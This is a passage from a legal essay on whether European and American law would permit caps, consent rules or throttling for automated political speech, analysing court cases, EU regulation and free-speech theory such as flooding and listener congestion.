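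Five of the dissenting judges complained of a double standard, because the court had found almost the same ban unnecessary in Switzerland. They wrote that nobody had identified a powerful group threatening British debate, and that a rule meant to help small organisations kept them off television altogether. Levelling a pitch is one thing, they said, but "it is another to lock the gates to the cricket field". The other three dissenters thought that the internet was gradually gaining the same influence as broadcasting, if not more. They added that a company could use animals in television advertisements to sell its products, while a group that objected could not buy an advertisement in reply.

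In a commentary named after the case, *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, Voorhoof (2013) calls the ruling controversial and notes how it differs from the court's earlier approach. A one-vote majority is a weak basis for predicting how the court would treat a new kind of limit, and the majority's view of the internet dates from 2013. If online speech now has as much influence as television, a state has a better reason to regulate it, but the state can no longer defend a restriction by arguing that speakers remain free online.

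### Foreign interference and bots

In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, then members of the British Parliament, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government had ignored Russian interference in elections. They relied on a separate guarantee of free elections, Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention. In July 2025, a chamber of seven judges unanimously found no violation, but it explained more fully than before what the article requires of states.

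If there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will leave voters' rights without any substance, the government may have to take protective measures and keep them under review. It has no separate duty to investigate every arguable claim of interference. But because a government cannot protect voters from a threat it knows nothing about, a flagrant failure to look into credible allegations could still put it in breach.

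The chamber included equality of opportunity between candidates among the conditions for a free election. This goes beyond Bowman, which merely allowed states to pursue equality. But the duty is modest. The chamber recalled an earlier case about biased Russian television, in which the court thought opposition parties probably lacked real equality on screen but held that Russia had done enough to avoid a violation.

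States have wide discretion over the measures they choose. They do not have to prove that an influence campaign changed votes, an effect the British Parliament's intelligence committee had called difficult or impossible to assess. Massachusetts, by contrast, lost Bellotti partly because it lacked evidence.

The judges combined this freedom with a warning that there is "a very fine line" between tackling disinformation and outright censorship. They said that countermeasures can interfere with people's right to receive information, especially before an election, and that a government might use them to influence its own election. As an example of a measure that breached the Convention, they cited Russia's practice of labelling organisations, news outlets and individuals as foreign agents.

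Britain's response did not cap the volume of speech. Parliament had required online campaign material to carry the name and address of its promoter, restricted election spending by outsiders to British-based organisations and eligible voters abroad, and made foreign interference a crime. It had also made platforms answerable to a regulator for illegal content.

The chamber dealt with deception by a hostile state and did not consider whether a government could limit bots because they post too much. Judge András Jakab came closer to that question in a separate opinion, arguing that the "noise" of digital disinformation can become so loud that it violates people's right to receive information, and that the court's 2013 view of the internet no longer holds. His proposals included letting users screen out bots and delaying posts by a few hours, with an exemption for media companies that check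 their facts. He conceded that the Convention requires none of these measures specifically, but thought that states must weigh such options openly and update their rules regularly. His colleagues did not sign the opinion, so it is not a precedent.

### Rules already in force

Many European countries have had equality rules for decades. In 1999 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, said that states that allow paid political advertising may consider limiting how much space each party or candidate can buy. The advice isn't binding, but it shows that European governments regarded a quota on political messages as an ordinary option.

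British election rules limit spending. In the last weeks before the 2024 general election, a candidate could spend £11,390 plus 8 or 12 pence per registered voter, or about £17,000 in a typical town constituency. A party that contested every seat in Great Britain could spend a little over £34 million nationally. These limits restrain leaflets and paid advertisements well because both are expensive, but they hardly restrain automated posts. At a tenth of a penny per post, the £700 that someone in Bowman's position may now spend would buy 700,000 posts.

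During the official campaign, which starts about two weeks before the first round of a presidential election, French television and radio stations must give every candidate the same speaking time. In 2022 Nathalie Arthaud, who won 0.6 percent of the vote, was entitled to as much speaking time as Emmanuel Macron. In earlier weeks stations follow a looser standard called equity, which takes account of past results, opinion polls and each candidate's part in the campaign. French law also bans commercial advertising for election purposes in the press and in audiovisual media for six months before a vote.

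Germany's system grew out of rulings by its Federal Constitutional Court, which has held since 1961 that broadcasting must not be controlled by the state or any single social group. Representatives of parties, churches, unions and other groups sit on the supervisory councils of public broadcasters. For private television, the law presumes that a company has too much power over opinion once its channels have a 30 percent audience share. Parties receive campaign airtime in proportion to their importance, which authorities judge largely by past votes, though any party with a parliamentary group must get at least half as much as the largest party.

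Only some of these rules limit how much anyone may say, and none of them counts posts.

| Rule | What it controls | Does it limit volume? |
|---|---|---|
| British spending limits | Campaign money | Indirectly, where speech is expensive |
| British ban on political advertising | Paid slots on television and radio | Yes, to zero on those media |
| French equal speaking time | Candidates' minutes on air | Yes, relative to rivals |
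| German broadcasting rules | Ownership, supervision and campaign slots | Only for campaign slots |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | How large platforms manage risk | No, though a platform may choose to |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Labels, records and targeting of political advertisements | No, apart from foreign sponsors near a vote |

### European Union law

The last two rows of the table list laws of the European Union, which has 27 member countries and is separate from the Council of Europe. The Digital Services Act governs online platforms, and its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

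Article 34 requires these platforms to assess every year how their services might harm, among other things, elections, public debate and fundamental rights. They must consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", which includes bot networks. Article 35 then requires reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks, such as changes to a platform's design, moderation or recommendation software. Platforms mostly choose the measures themselves. A platform could slow accounts that post 500 times a day, or it could improve its detection of fake accounts and leave the number of posts alone.

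The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest services, can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2024, days after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election amid evidence of a coordinated online campaign, the Commission opened a case to determine whether TikTok had dealt properly with the risk of automated manipulation of its recommendations. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 it widened a separate investigation of X to cover how the company manages the risks of its recommendation software. The investigations of recommendations bear more directly on amplification than the fine, which enforced honesty and openness.

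Regulation 2024/900 governs political advertising, and most of it has applied since October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor and the vote it concerns, with a notice giving details such as the amount paid. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising. Everyone else may buy as much as national law allows. The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so it largely does not apply to an unpaid supporter whose AI agent posts all day.

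A transparency rule can still reduce the volume of speech. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the new rules applied, saying the rules were too burdensome or uncertain. A small party can no longer pay to reach voters on those services, while a party with millions of followers can still reach voters there for free.

### Three objections

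Critics say that these rules protect incumbents. Animal Defenders International argued that judges should not defer to a Parliament whose parties benefited from the ban, since they had free broadcasts and their critics had none. The British government replied that politicians also do well in an unregulated system, citing the United States. It could also point to support for the ban from independent bodies such as the Electoral Commission. That reply is reasonable for a ban that keeps every party from buying time, but weaker for rules that allocate airtime by past results, because they give the most time to the parties that are already winning. France avoids the problem in the last two weeks of the campaign by ignoring past results, but only for candidates who have already qualified for the ballot.

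The applicants in Strasbourg were an anti-abortion campaigner, two animal-protection groups and a pensioners' party with its broadcaster, none of them a rich company. The British government answered that small groups would lose even without a ban, because an advertisement against keeping primates, for example, might draw an avalanche of replies from better-funded opponents. The campaigners' own evidence was that businesses spend more on advertising in a day than charities and campaign groups spend in a year. The government's argument is persuasive for television, which few small groups can afford, but not for cheap automated posts.

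The remaining objection is that lawmakers wrote the rules when there were few channels. If a country has three television stations, an hour given to one party is unavailable to its rivals, whereas a post on social media leaves room for everyone else's. Defenders of the rules can answer that the 2013 majority relied less on the number of channels than on their influence and cost, and that an audience's time is still limited. The point about influence is fair, and Jakab's opinion strengthens it. But the point about cost weakens the case for limiting machine-generated speech, because the majority worried about advertisements priced beyond the reach of most campaign groups. A government that wanted to extend the rules to such speech would do better to rely on Lord Bingham's fear of repetition, which does not depend on price.

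### How Article 10 would treat the model laws

Under the court's settled case law, a state may pursue equality between candidates, may restrict speech more tightly near an election, and may adopt a general rule without exceptions if its legislature has examined the rule carefully and speakers keep other outlets. A rule that amounts to a total barrier breaches Article 10, and a general rule can breach it when applied to a small group that the rule was supposed to help. The court has not ruled on a cap on the number of posts, so any view of laws A to D is an inference from cases about leaflets and television.

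Law C, the equal campaign allowance, has a much better chance in Europe than in the United States. It applies only during the campaign, treats rivals alike and doesn't limit posts that people type themselves. The size of the allowance would matter, since ten automated posts for a whole campaign would be much like the £5 spending limit. Front groups are the larger practical weakness, because under a limit of 2,000 posts, a wealthy backer could set up 50 campaign groups and have 100,000. The state would therefore need to register groups and treat those with a common funder as one.

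The outcome for Law A is harder to predict. A year-round limit would not make the law fail on its own, because the 2013 majority accepted that debate also needs protection between elections. But equality between candidates cannot justify a law that also covers football scores and weather warnings, so a government would have to argue that the limit protects the public's right to receive information. The law would also restrict the outlet that the 2013 majority had treated as open. The government would have a fair case if the legislature had studied the effects of 50 posts a day and could explain why it did not choose 500, but a poor one if the legislature had copied the number from X.

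Law B is again the safest. With some exceptions, EU law already requires businesses to get people's consent before sending them marketing by email or automated call. A court would look more closely at law B's effect on political canvassing, because few people have asked to hear from a new party.

Law D interferes less than a ban because slowed posts still appear. This makes it easier to defend as proportionate, as does its resemblance to the delay that Jakab proposed. But a delay can be serious for a campaigner answering a false claim the day before a vote. The Poway filter also illustrates the risk that a platform will slow a person it has mistaken for a bot, so the law would need a quick way to appeal. An EU country would face a further obstacle outside Article 10. The Digital Services Act replaces differing national rules on platform risks with a single set, so it is doubtful whether any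 member country could enact law D alone.

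## Limiting volume to keep the marketplace of ideas working

Lord Bingham worried about what constant repetition does to audiences. A campaign that repeats a claim 10,000 times may leave its rivals free to speak, but it can also lead voters to believe the claim simply because they have heard it so often, or leave them too tired to look at anything else. American law also has a tradition of considering free speech from the listener's side. A state that cannot equalize voices could use that tradition to defend a limit on volume, although American judges usually cite the marketplace of ideas as a reason to strike limits down.

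### From Mill to Meiklejohn

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society harms itself when it silences an opinion, even one that nearly everybody rejects. The opinion may be true, or partly true. If it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it hold the truth as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. Mill assumed that people would hear the other side and have time to weigh it, though he didn't compare debate to a market.

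The market comparison comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in Abrams v. United States (1919), in which the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of up to 20 years for immigrants who had scattered leaflets in New York against American intervention in Russia. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Eight years later Justice Louis Brandeis turned this into practical advice, writing that the remedy for bad speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". People who quote him tend to leave out his condition that there must be time to expose the falsehood through discussion.

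The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn preferred to think of public debate as a town meeting. In a 1948 book he described citizens who meet to settle public business, with a moderator who calls on them in turn and stops anyone who wanders off the subject. What matters there is "not that everyone shall speak, but that everything worth saying shall be said". Meiklejohn thought that if twenty people agree and one reads out their argument, the other nineteen would be out of order if they insisted on reading it again. A program that sends a city council 10,000 rewordings of one comment does much the same. Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, explains that for Meiklejohn the First Amendment served only democratic self-government. On that view, a rule that stops the nineteen deprives nobody of anything important.

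The legal scholar Robert Post objected that the public, unlike a meeting, has no agenda. A moderator can rule a speech irrelevant because the meeting has already agreed what it is deciding. Citizens disagree even about what they should be deciding, so an official who could declare a subject exhausted would have great power over politics. Repetition can also be useful. A petition is almost all repetition, but a legislator learns from it how many people care. Software weakens this defence of repetition, because 10,000 comments no longer show that 10,000 people wrote them.

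### Flooding as censorship

In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argues that judges built modern free-speech law in the early twentieth century on the assumptions that few people would bother to speak publicly, that listeners had time for those who did, and that the main danger was a government punishing speakers. Since then speech has become abundant and attention scarce. The economist Herbert Simon predicted this in 1971, writing that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention".

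Someone who wants to silence a critic can leave her free to speak and bury what she says. Wu calls this flooding, or reverse censorship. It has an advantage over arresting her, since an arrest tends to draw attention to her. Researchers Wu cites estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly cheerful ones that change the subject. Holmes's marketplace of ideas assumes that people compare ideas once someone has stated them, and a flood can prevent that comparison.

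Wu suggests that Congress could give major platforms a general duty to police fake users and remove propaganda robots. But he admits that laws against flooding raise harder constitutional questions than laws against threats, and he would not favour a rule requiring fair coverage on social media. Geoffrey Stone, in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that the First Amendment has been extraordinarily successful against its main target, government censorship. This matters for caps because a cap is itself a government limit on speech. Wu's clearest example is a government that floods its own citizens, and a cap on private posts would not stop that government. Rebecca Tushnet, also writing for the Institute, noted that courts already worry about crowding out when a state orders a company to print a warning, and consider how the warning affects the company's other messages.

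A flood can harm listeners in three ways, which often occur together but call for different remedies.

### Congestion

A reader who spends 30 seconds on each post can read 120 in an hour. If there are 1,000 posts on a subject, she sees about one in eight, and if there are 10,000, she sees one in 83. The sender of the extra 9,000 does not compensate her for the time they take up, just as a driver who joins a crowded road does not compensate the drivers he delays. Economists call such uncompensated harm an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulating a market.

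Editors used to do much of the work of checking and selecting information for readers. Hurwitz (2019), in *Madison and Shannon on Social Media*, imagines a million readers who rely on ten newspapers or broadcasters to do this. If the ten disappear and each reader has to do the checking, the total effort rises 100,000-fold, and nearly all of it duplicates what other readers are doing.

Suppose 1,000 people each post once about a rent ordinance and programs add 9,000 posts, so that people wrote 10 percent of the total. If a feed picks posts at random, someone who reads 50 will see about five by people. She would have to read about 500 to see 50 by people.

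The effect of a cap depends on the number of senders. If one company sent all 9,000 posts, law A would cut them to 50 and the human share would rise to 95 percent. If 180 companies sent 50 each, law A would change nothing. A filter's effect depends instead on its accuracy. A filter that catches 90 percent of the automated posts and wrongly removes 5 percent of the human ones leaves 950 human posts out of 1,850, or 51 percent. If it catches 99 percent, the human share is 91 percent. A good filter therefore raises the human share more than a cap does when the automated posts come from many senders.

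Platforms rank posts rather than showing them at random, so ten automated posts at the top of the ranking may do much more harm than 9,000 at the bottom.

### False popularity

People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it. Wu cites Philip Howard, who ran a research project on computational propaganda at Oxford, as saying that voters are strongly influenced by what they think their neighbours think. Fake crowds at the right moment can therefore create support for an idea.

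False popularity can do harm without overload. Thirty fake accounts in a village group of 200 people can mislead everyone there with posts that may take only a few minutes to read. Conversely, a weather office that sends 9,000 clearly labelled alerts may clog a feed without deceiving anybody. The natural remedy for false popularity is a rule that makes automated accounts identify themselves, which corrects the apparent number of supporters without limiting volume. A cap is a poor substitute, because under law A one person could still invent 50 supporters a day.

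### Speech that makes other speech useless

Hurwitz makes the stronger claim that, past some point, even true and well-meant speech does damage because listeners can no longer tell good information from bad. Suppose 100 online reports say a river has burst its banks, and 90 of them come from residents who saw it. A person who reads one would be wise to move her car. If programs add 900 invented reports, only 9 percent are genuine, and a sensible reader ignores them all, including her neighbour's, even though nobody has silenced him or rebutted what he said.

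Some evidence suggests that people react this way. Dawood describes an experiment in which deepfakes, or realistic fake videos, mainly left viewers unsure what was true rather than deceiving them. That uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. The experiment tested the effect of fake videos, not the volume of speech, so it supports only part of Hurwitz's claim.

Hurwitz takes the idea of noise from Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon worked out the fastest rate at which a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry information reliably:

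C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

The capacity of a noisy channel, in bits per second, is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz), S is the signal power and N is the noise power. With B = 1 and a signal three times as strong as the noise, capacity is log₂ 4, which is 2. If the noise doubles, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1.5 and capacity falls to log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32. If the noise doubles again, capacity falls to about 0.81.

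A speaker at a loud party can make herself heard again by raising her voice. But her voice is noise to everyone else, so they raise theirs, and soon nobody can hear much. Hurwitz concludes that answering bad speech with more speech works in a quiet room but backfires in a noisy one. He also gives the example of a line that can carry 100 words a minute. If someone talks at 120, the listener may catch only half the words, so the speaker would get more across by slowing down. Hurwitz links this to James Madison, who valued the country's size and its slow institutions because they gave people time to cool off before acting.

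### Where the analogy stops

Shannon's formula is exact for a channel with steady random noise, but it is a metaphor when applied to public debate, where nobody can measure the signal (S) or the noise (N). Whether a post is signal or noise depends on the reader, since a post about rents is useful to a tenant and a nuisance to someone looking for football scores. Posts also arrive one at a time, unlike voices at a party, and a reader can skip one without missing the next.

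The telephone illustration goes beyond what Shannon proved. He showed that errors are unavoidable above capacity, but not that the listener must then receive less than the capacity. A well-designed system can drop the surplus words and still deliver the full 100. The number falls to 60 only if nothing sorts the words before they reach the listener, so the mathematics supports filters better than it supports a general limit on speaking.

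Linguists have found that speakers of different languages convey information at a similar rate, around 39 bits per second. Spanish speakers, for example, produce more syllables per second than English speakers, but each syllable carries less information. This suggests that people share a limit on how fast they can process speech, but it doesn't show how many arguments a voter can weigh during a month-long campaign.

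Hurwitz begins by saying that the internet has unquestionably pushed people past their limit, but concludes only that it may have. He rejects direct government regulation of online speech, and neither of his two proposals would cap the number of posts. The first relies on new intermediaries, which he hopes will filter information before it reaches readers. The second, from later work, would let American platforms keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they use reasonable filtering technology, a standard he thought most of them already met.

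### Rights to very large audiences

Another argument for limits is based on how many people a speaker reaches. Erin Miller, in *Amplified Speech*, compares a man who wears a jacket insulting the oil industry into a courthouse with a chief executive who spends $100,000 on advertisements for a pipeline. American law gives both the same protection. Miller would protect what they say equally, but not the size of their audiences.

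The argument starts from what a speaker gains with each additional listener. People need to talk to others to form their own beliefs and to have others recognise who they are. Friends, colleagues and a varied group of people who answer back can meet those needs, and the two-millionth viewer adds very little. Speakers also have an interest in taking part in politics, but that interest justifies at most an equal share of attention for each citizen, since millions of people cannot listen to everybody. Miller concludes that if the law protects a right to address millions, it must do so mainly for the audience's benefit. Such a right doesn't cover uses that stop the audience from judging well.

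Miller argues that good judgment requires most citizens to hear a wide range of views, obscure views to have a realistic chance of spreading if people find them persuasive, and opponents to answer each other at least sometimes. A state could protect these conditions with narrow rules that limit mass amplification, which Miller very roughly defines as reaching a few million people in the United States.

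Wanting a working marketplace of ideas is different from wanting equality among speakers. Suppose ten rich people own the ten largest channels, argue for ten different policies, answer one another and give newcomers airtime. Miller's conditions could all hold, even though everyone else has far less voice. If 1,000 people instead have identical channels and all repeat the same opinion, the speakers are equal but the audience hears only one view.

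Miller's argument concerns how many people a speaker reaches, while law A counts posts, so the argument covers less automated speech than one might expect. An agent that sends a personal message to each of 100,000 voters still reaches far fewer than a few million people, and a bot whose fifty-first post reaches twelve followers has no larger an audience than the man in the jacket. Reaching millions may also matter more to speakers than Miller allows. A campaigner who has spent her life trying to change one law may feel that reaching millions is the whole point of speaking. Miller treats that as an interest in results, which falls outside the core of free speech. American courts haven't adopted that distinction, and Miller accepts that the theory may be right only if rulings such as Citizens United are wrong.

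### What the Supreme Court has accepted

The Supreme Court came closest to putting listeners first in Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC (1969). The Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover public issues fairly and to give people time to answer personal attacks. A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The justices upheld the rules and wrote that "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters" came first. They reasoned that frequencies are scarce and that two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the government has to choose who may broadcast and may attach conditions.

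Defenders of a cap can argue that attention is now the scarce resource. But the Court has applied Red Lion narrowly. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, and in 1997 it declined to treat the internet as scarce. The Federal Communications Commission had dropped its fairness doctrine in 1987.

Turner Broadcasting v. FCC is a more useful precedent because it didn't depend on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. A 1992 law made cable companies reserve some channels for local broadcast stations. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* explains that the justices found the rule content-neutral in 1994, sent the case back for more facts, and upheld the rule in 1997 by a five-justice majority under intermediate scrutiny. According to the 1997 opinion, reproduced by the University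 of Oregon, one of the important interests the law served was spreading information "from a multiplicity of sources". Justice Stephen Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote, declined to rely on the government's argument about fair competition. He supported the law because it gave viewers a richer mix of programmes, though he acknowledged that it seriously burdened free speech.

Turner helps a state defend its purpose more than its method. The cable law added voices to what viewers could choose from, while a cap on posts removes some. Each cable company also controlled the wire into its subscribers' homes, and no bot operator has that kind of control over access to a reader. Congress had held three years of hearings, and the trial court spent another 18 months collecting evidence that local stations were in danger. A state relying on Turner would need comparable evidence that floods of machine-generated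 posts keep other sources from reaching people.

Supporters and opponents of volume limits can both quote the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how platforms remove or demote posts, because officials believed that the platforms were silencing conservatives. All nine justices sent the cases back, since the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole. In further guidance, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a well-functioning sphere of expression, where citizens get information from many sources, is "the whole project of the First Amendment", and that government can protect this access with measures such as competition law. But she added that a state needs a stronger justification than the claim that its law is "improving, or better balancing, the marketplace of ideas".

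The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *NetChoice and the "Informational Interest"* takes this to mean that government may not silence some speakers in the belief that doing so will improve speech overall. If that is right, the marketplace rationale cannot succeed in American courts. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* reads the principle more narrowly, as concerning laws that force a private speaker to present views it has rejected in order to "rejigger the expressive realm". Florida and Texas wanted a different mix of opinions on the platforms, whereas a daily limit that applies to every opinion doesn't require an official to decide which ones are missing. Law A also doesn't require platforms to carry anything. The narrower reading seems better, although a judge hostile to caps could easily choose the broader one.

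The guidance also has less authority than it might appear to. National Review reports that Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, complained that the opinion was full of "nonbinding dicta", or remarks that the decision didn't require. Dawood notes that Alito himself described Florida's law as an attempt to stop platforms from "distorting public discourse", which sounds much like the antidistortion interest that conservative justices rejected in Citizens United. Justices in both wings of the Court can evidently worry about distorted debate, though they blame different people for it.

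### Equality by another name

A critic can argue that the marketplace rationale is equalization under a more acceptable name. In the rent example, law A cuts one company's posts from 9,000 to 50, and the human share rises from 10 to 95 percent. The law restricts one speaker and enhances the relative voice of others, which Buckley forbids. The history of the antidistortion interest supports the critic. Marshall insisted that it wasn't about equal influence, but the majority in Citizens United treated it as equalization, and even Dawood, who is sympathetic to regulation, says it ultimately rested on equality.

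The best way to tell the two rationales apart is to change the facts and see which one still supports a limit. If every resident's agent posts its full allowance, as in the example of the city with five million posts a day, residents have equal voices but there are too many posts to follow, so only the marketplace rationale supports a complaint. If a columnist has two million readers and her neighbour has six, their voices are very unequal, but one column a week overloads nobody, so only the equality rationale gives grounds to object. The two rationales also protect different people, since equalizing voices protects speakers and the marketplace rationale protects listeners. Even a listener who agrees with every word of a 10,000-comment campaign loses something if she cannot find the other side's best argument.

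The reasons are therefore distinct, but a legislature has to write a law that matches the reason it gives. The 10 percent figure measures who is speaking. A reader has no reason to prefer a dull human post to a useful automated one unless she wants to know what her neighbours think. A law meant to serve listeners would count distinct arguments or sources. It might count 10,000 rewordings of a comment once and still allow a bot to translate the council's minutes into twelve languages.

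A limit on repetition requires someone to decide which posts repeat one another. A computer can match identical text without judging the message, but to catch paraphrases it has to compare meanings. The Supreme Court held in City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022) that a rule about signs isn't content-based merely because an official must read a sign to apply it. That gives a state some room to compare posts, but deciding that two political arguments are the same takes far more judgment than checking whether a sign advertises a business at another address.

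The reply also doesn't answer Kavanaugh's sentence in NRSC v. FEC, because a cap for the sake of listeners still has the government deciding how much speech is too much. Kagan wrote in Moody that judgments about the right balance belong to "speakers and their audiences". A state's limit is therefore easier to defend if the audience chooses it, or if the state is itself the audience, like a council that has to read the comments it receives.

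### How the theory treats the model laws

Law A fits the marketplace rationale poorly because it counts posts whether or not they crowd anyone's feed. Posts to an account's own followers don't take anyone else's attention, so the rationale supports exempting them. The cap would then cover automated replies, comments and posts that platforms recommend to strangers, and it would still work only against floods from a few senders.

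Law B deals directly with congestion, since every message takes time from a particular person who can say whether she wants it. But listeners also have a right to receive speech they didn't request. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. Justice William Brennan wrote that it would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". Law B is easier to defend because it lets a set number of messages through and applies to every opinion, but a limit close to zero would be much like the Post Office's rule.

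The theory gives almost no support to law C. If 40 campaigns each send 2,000 posts, voters face 80,000, and dividing them equally doesn't make them easier to read. The law would also stop a campaign's software from answering voters' questions. Miller's conditions could favour a larger allowance for an obscure party, because its ideas need more exposure to have a chance of spreading.

Law D comes closest to addressing Wu and Miller's concern, because recommendations largely determine what people see. It is also the law most vulnerable to challenge under Moody, because the state would be telling platforms how to arrange their feeds. A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring large platforms to offer each user a setting that slows or hides automated accounts. Dawood includes greater user control among the modest measures that may still be open to American governments, but warns that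 people may use it to avoid opposing views. A platform could still object to having to build the setting, which would work only as well as the platform could recognise automated accounts.

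## Treating volume as noise: limits on the manner of speaking

A legislature that defends a cap on automated speech as a way to improve debate has to define better debate. It can avoid much of that difficulty by treating volume as a nuisance, as cities treat loud music at night. American judges have long let the state regulate when, where and how people speak, as long as the rules don't depend on what people say. Lawyers call these rules time, place and manner restrictions. The doctrine took shape around loudspeakers, and judges later applied it to automated telephone calls, which are the closest precedent for limits on speech by software.

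### Sound trucks

In the 1940s, preachers, unions and candidates drove around American towns with loudspeakers mounted on cars. Lockport, New York, allowed loudspeakers only with the police chief's permission. Samuel Saia, a Jehovah's Witnesses minister, amplified Sunday lectures in a park there until the chief, citing complaints, refused him a new permit. Saia used his loudspeakers without a permit four times, and the police court fined him and sentenced him to jail.

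In *Saia v. New York* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to strike down an ordinance that required the police chief's permission to use loudspeakers. The chief could refuse for any reason, so he could block a sermon he disliked by citing its noise. Justice William O. Douglas added that a city may limit decibels, hours and places through narrowly drawn rules. Justice Robert Jackson asked in dissent why a city that can control decibels can't set the limit at zero in some places. A cap on posts raises the same problem, because accepting that a legislature may set a limit doesn't settle how low that limit may be.

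Less than eight months later the justices accepted a stricter rule. Trenton, New Jersey, banned loudspeaker vehicles that emitted "loud and raucous noises" on any of its streets. Charles Kovacs had used a sound truck to play music and, apparently, to comment on a labour dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), again by 5 votes to 4, though the five didn't agree on the reasoning. Stanley Reed, writing for three of them, took the ordinance to cover only loud and raucous trucks. He observed that a pedestrian can refuse a pamphlet, while a person at home is "practically helpless to escape" a loudspeaker. Reed also thought that sound trucks weren't entitled to protection just because they were cheap, when speakers had other easy ways to reach the public.

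Jackson agreed with the result and wrote that free speech does not include using amplifiers "to drown out the natural speech of others". That phrase is very useful to defenders of a cap on bots. But he also wrote that each medium has its own dangers and is "a law unto itself", so in his view a ruling about sound trucks decided nothing about radio or newspapers.

Hugo Black objected in dissent that a complete ban on loudspeakers favours people who own newspapers and radio stations or can afford to advertise there. He would have accepted limits on how loudly or at what hours loudspeakers could be used. His objection also applies to a cap on automated posts.

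### The three-part test

Rock Against Racism, a group that campaigned through music, held yearly concerts at a bandshell in New York's Central Park. Neighbours and people in a nearby quiet meadow complained about the noise, and at one concert the police cut the power, which made the crowd hostile. The city then required all performers to use its sound equipment and technician. The group sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule 6–3 in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989).

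Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion sets out the test that courts still use:

1. The state must be able to justify the rule without referring to the content of the speech. Judges look mainly at the state's purpose, and a rule can be neutral even if it happens to affect some speakers more than others.
2. The rule must be narrowly tailored to serve a significant government interest. It need not be the least restrictive option, but it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
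3. The rule must leave open ample alternative channels for communicating the information.

Kennedy thought the bandshell rule easily met the third part. The concerts could go on, and a smaller audience was "of no consequence" unless the group showed that its remaining ways to communicate were inadequate.

Thurgood Marshall warned in dissent that under such a test a city could ban leaflets because a ban prevents litter more effectively than fines. The Supreme Court had rejected that reasoning in 1939, telling cities to punish people who actually litter. The Court moved partway towards Marshall's position in McCullen v. Coakley (2014), which struck down 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts. The state had to show that it had seriously tried, or at least considered, measures that restrict less speech. A state defending a cap on posts would therefore have to explain why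 spam filters or action against fake accounts would not be enough.

New York City rejected a fixed decibel limit because the same level affects listeners differently depending on the weather, the foliage and the size of the crowd. A limit of 50 automated posts a day has the same defect. That many could overwhelm a village group of 200 people but go unnoticed on a national platform. But if the legislature let an official adjust the number for each case, it would recreate the police chief's power in Lockport. New York City took a middle course by having its technician control the volume and defer to the performers on the mix, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for posts.

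Kennedy also noted that the rule did not affect the quantity of expression. A band could play as many songs as before, only more quietly. The justices had drawn the same distinction in Buckley when they refused to treat dollars like a sound truck's decibels. The word "volume" obscures this distinction because it can mean either loudness or amount. Law A limits amount, as a cap on the number of songs would.

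### Automated calls

Courts have also applied this doctrine to robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice and so are closer to software-generated speech. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed to them. Federal appeals courts upheld that law and similar state laws in several cases between 1995 and 2014.

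The fullest recent explanation comes from *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Zoeller* (2017), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana. Indiana barred recorded calls from automatic diallers unless the recipient had already consented or a live operator first obtained consent. It exempted schools calling parents, callers with a business or personal relationship with the recipient, and employers giving staff their work schedules. A veterans' group that wanted to make political calls argued that the law discriminated by content. Judge Frank Easterbrook disagreed because the exemptions depended on whom the caller was ringing, except the one for work schedules, which did not affect the group.

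Easterbrook wrote that every call uses some of the owner's precious time and mental energy. A recording frustrates the person who answers but costs the caller little, so without legal limits such calls multiply. He listed the group's other options, including television, websites, social media and calls by live people. He assumed that live operators were too expensive for the group in practice, but still upheld the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Hill* (2017).

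South Carolina lost a similar case two years earlier. Its law covered robocalls that sold things or concerned politics, but not religious messages or genuine opinion surveys (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Selective anti-robocall statute violates First Amendment*). The federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down (Justia, *Cahaly v. LaRosa, III*, 2015). Indiana won with a broader law that depended only on whether the recipient had agreed to the call.

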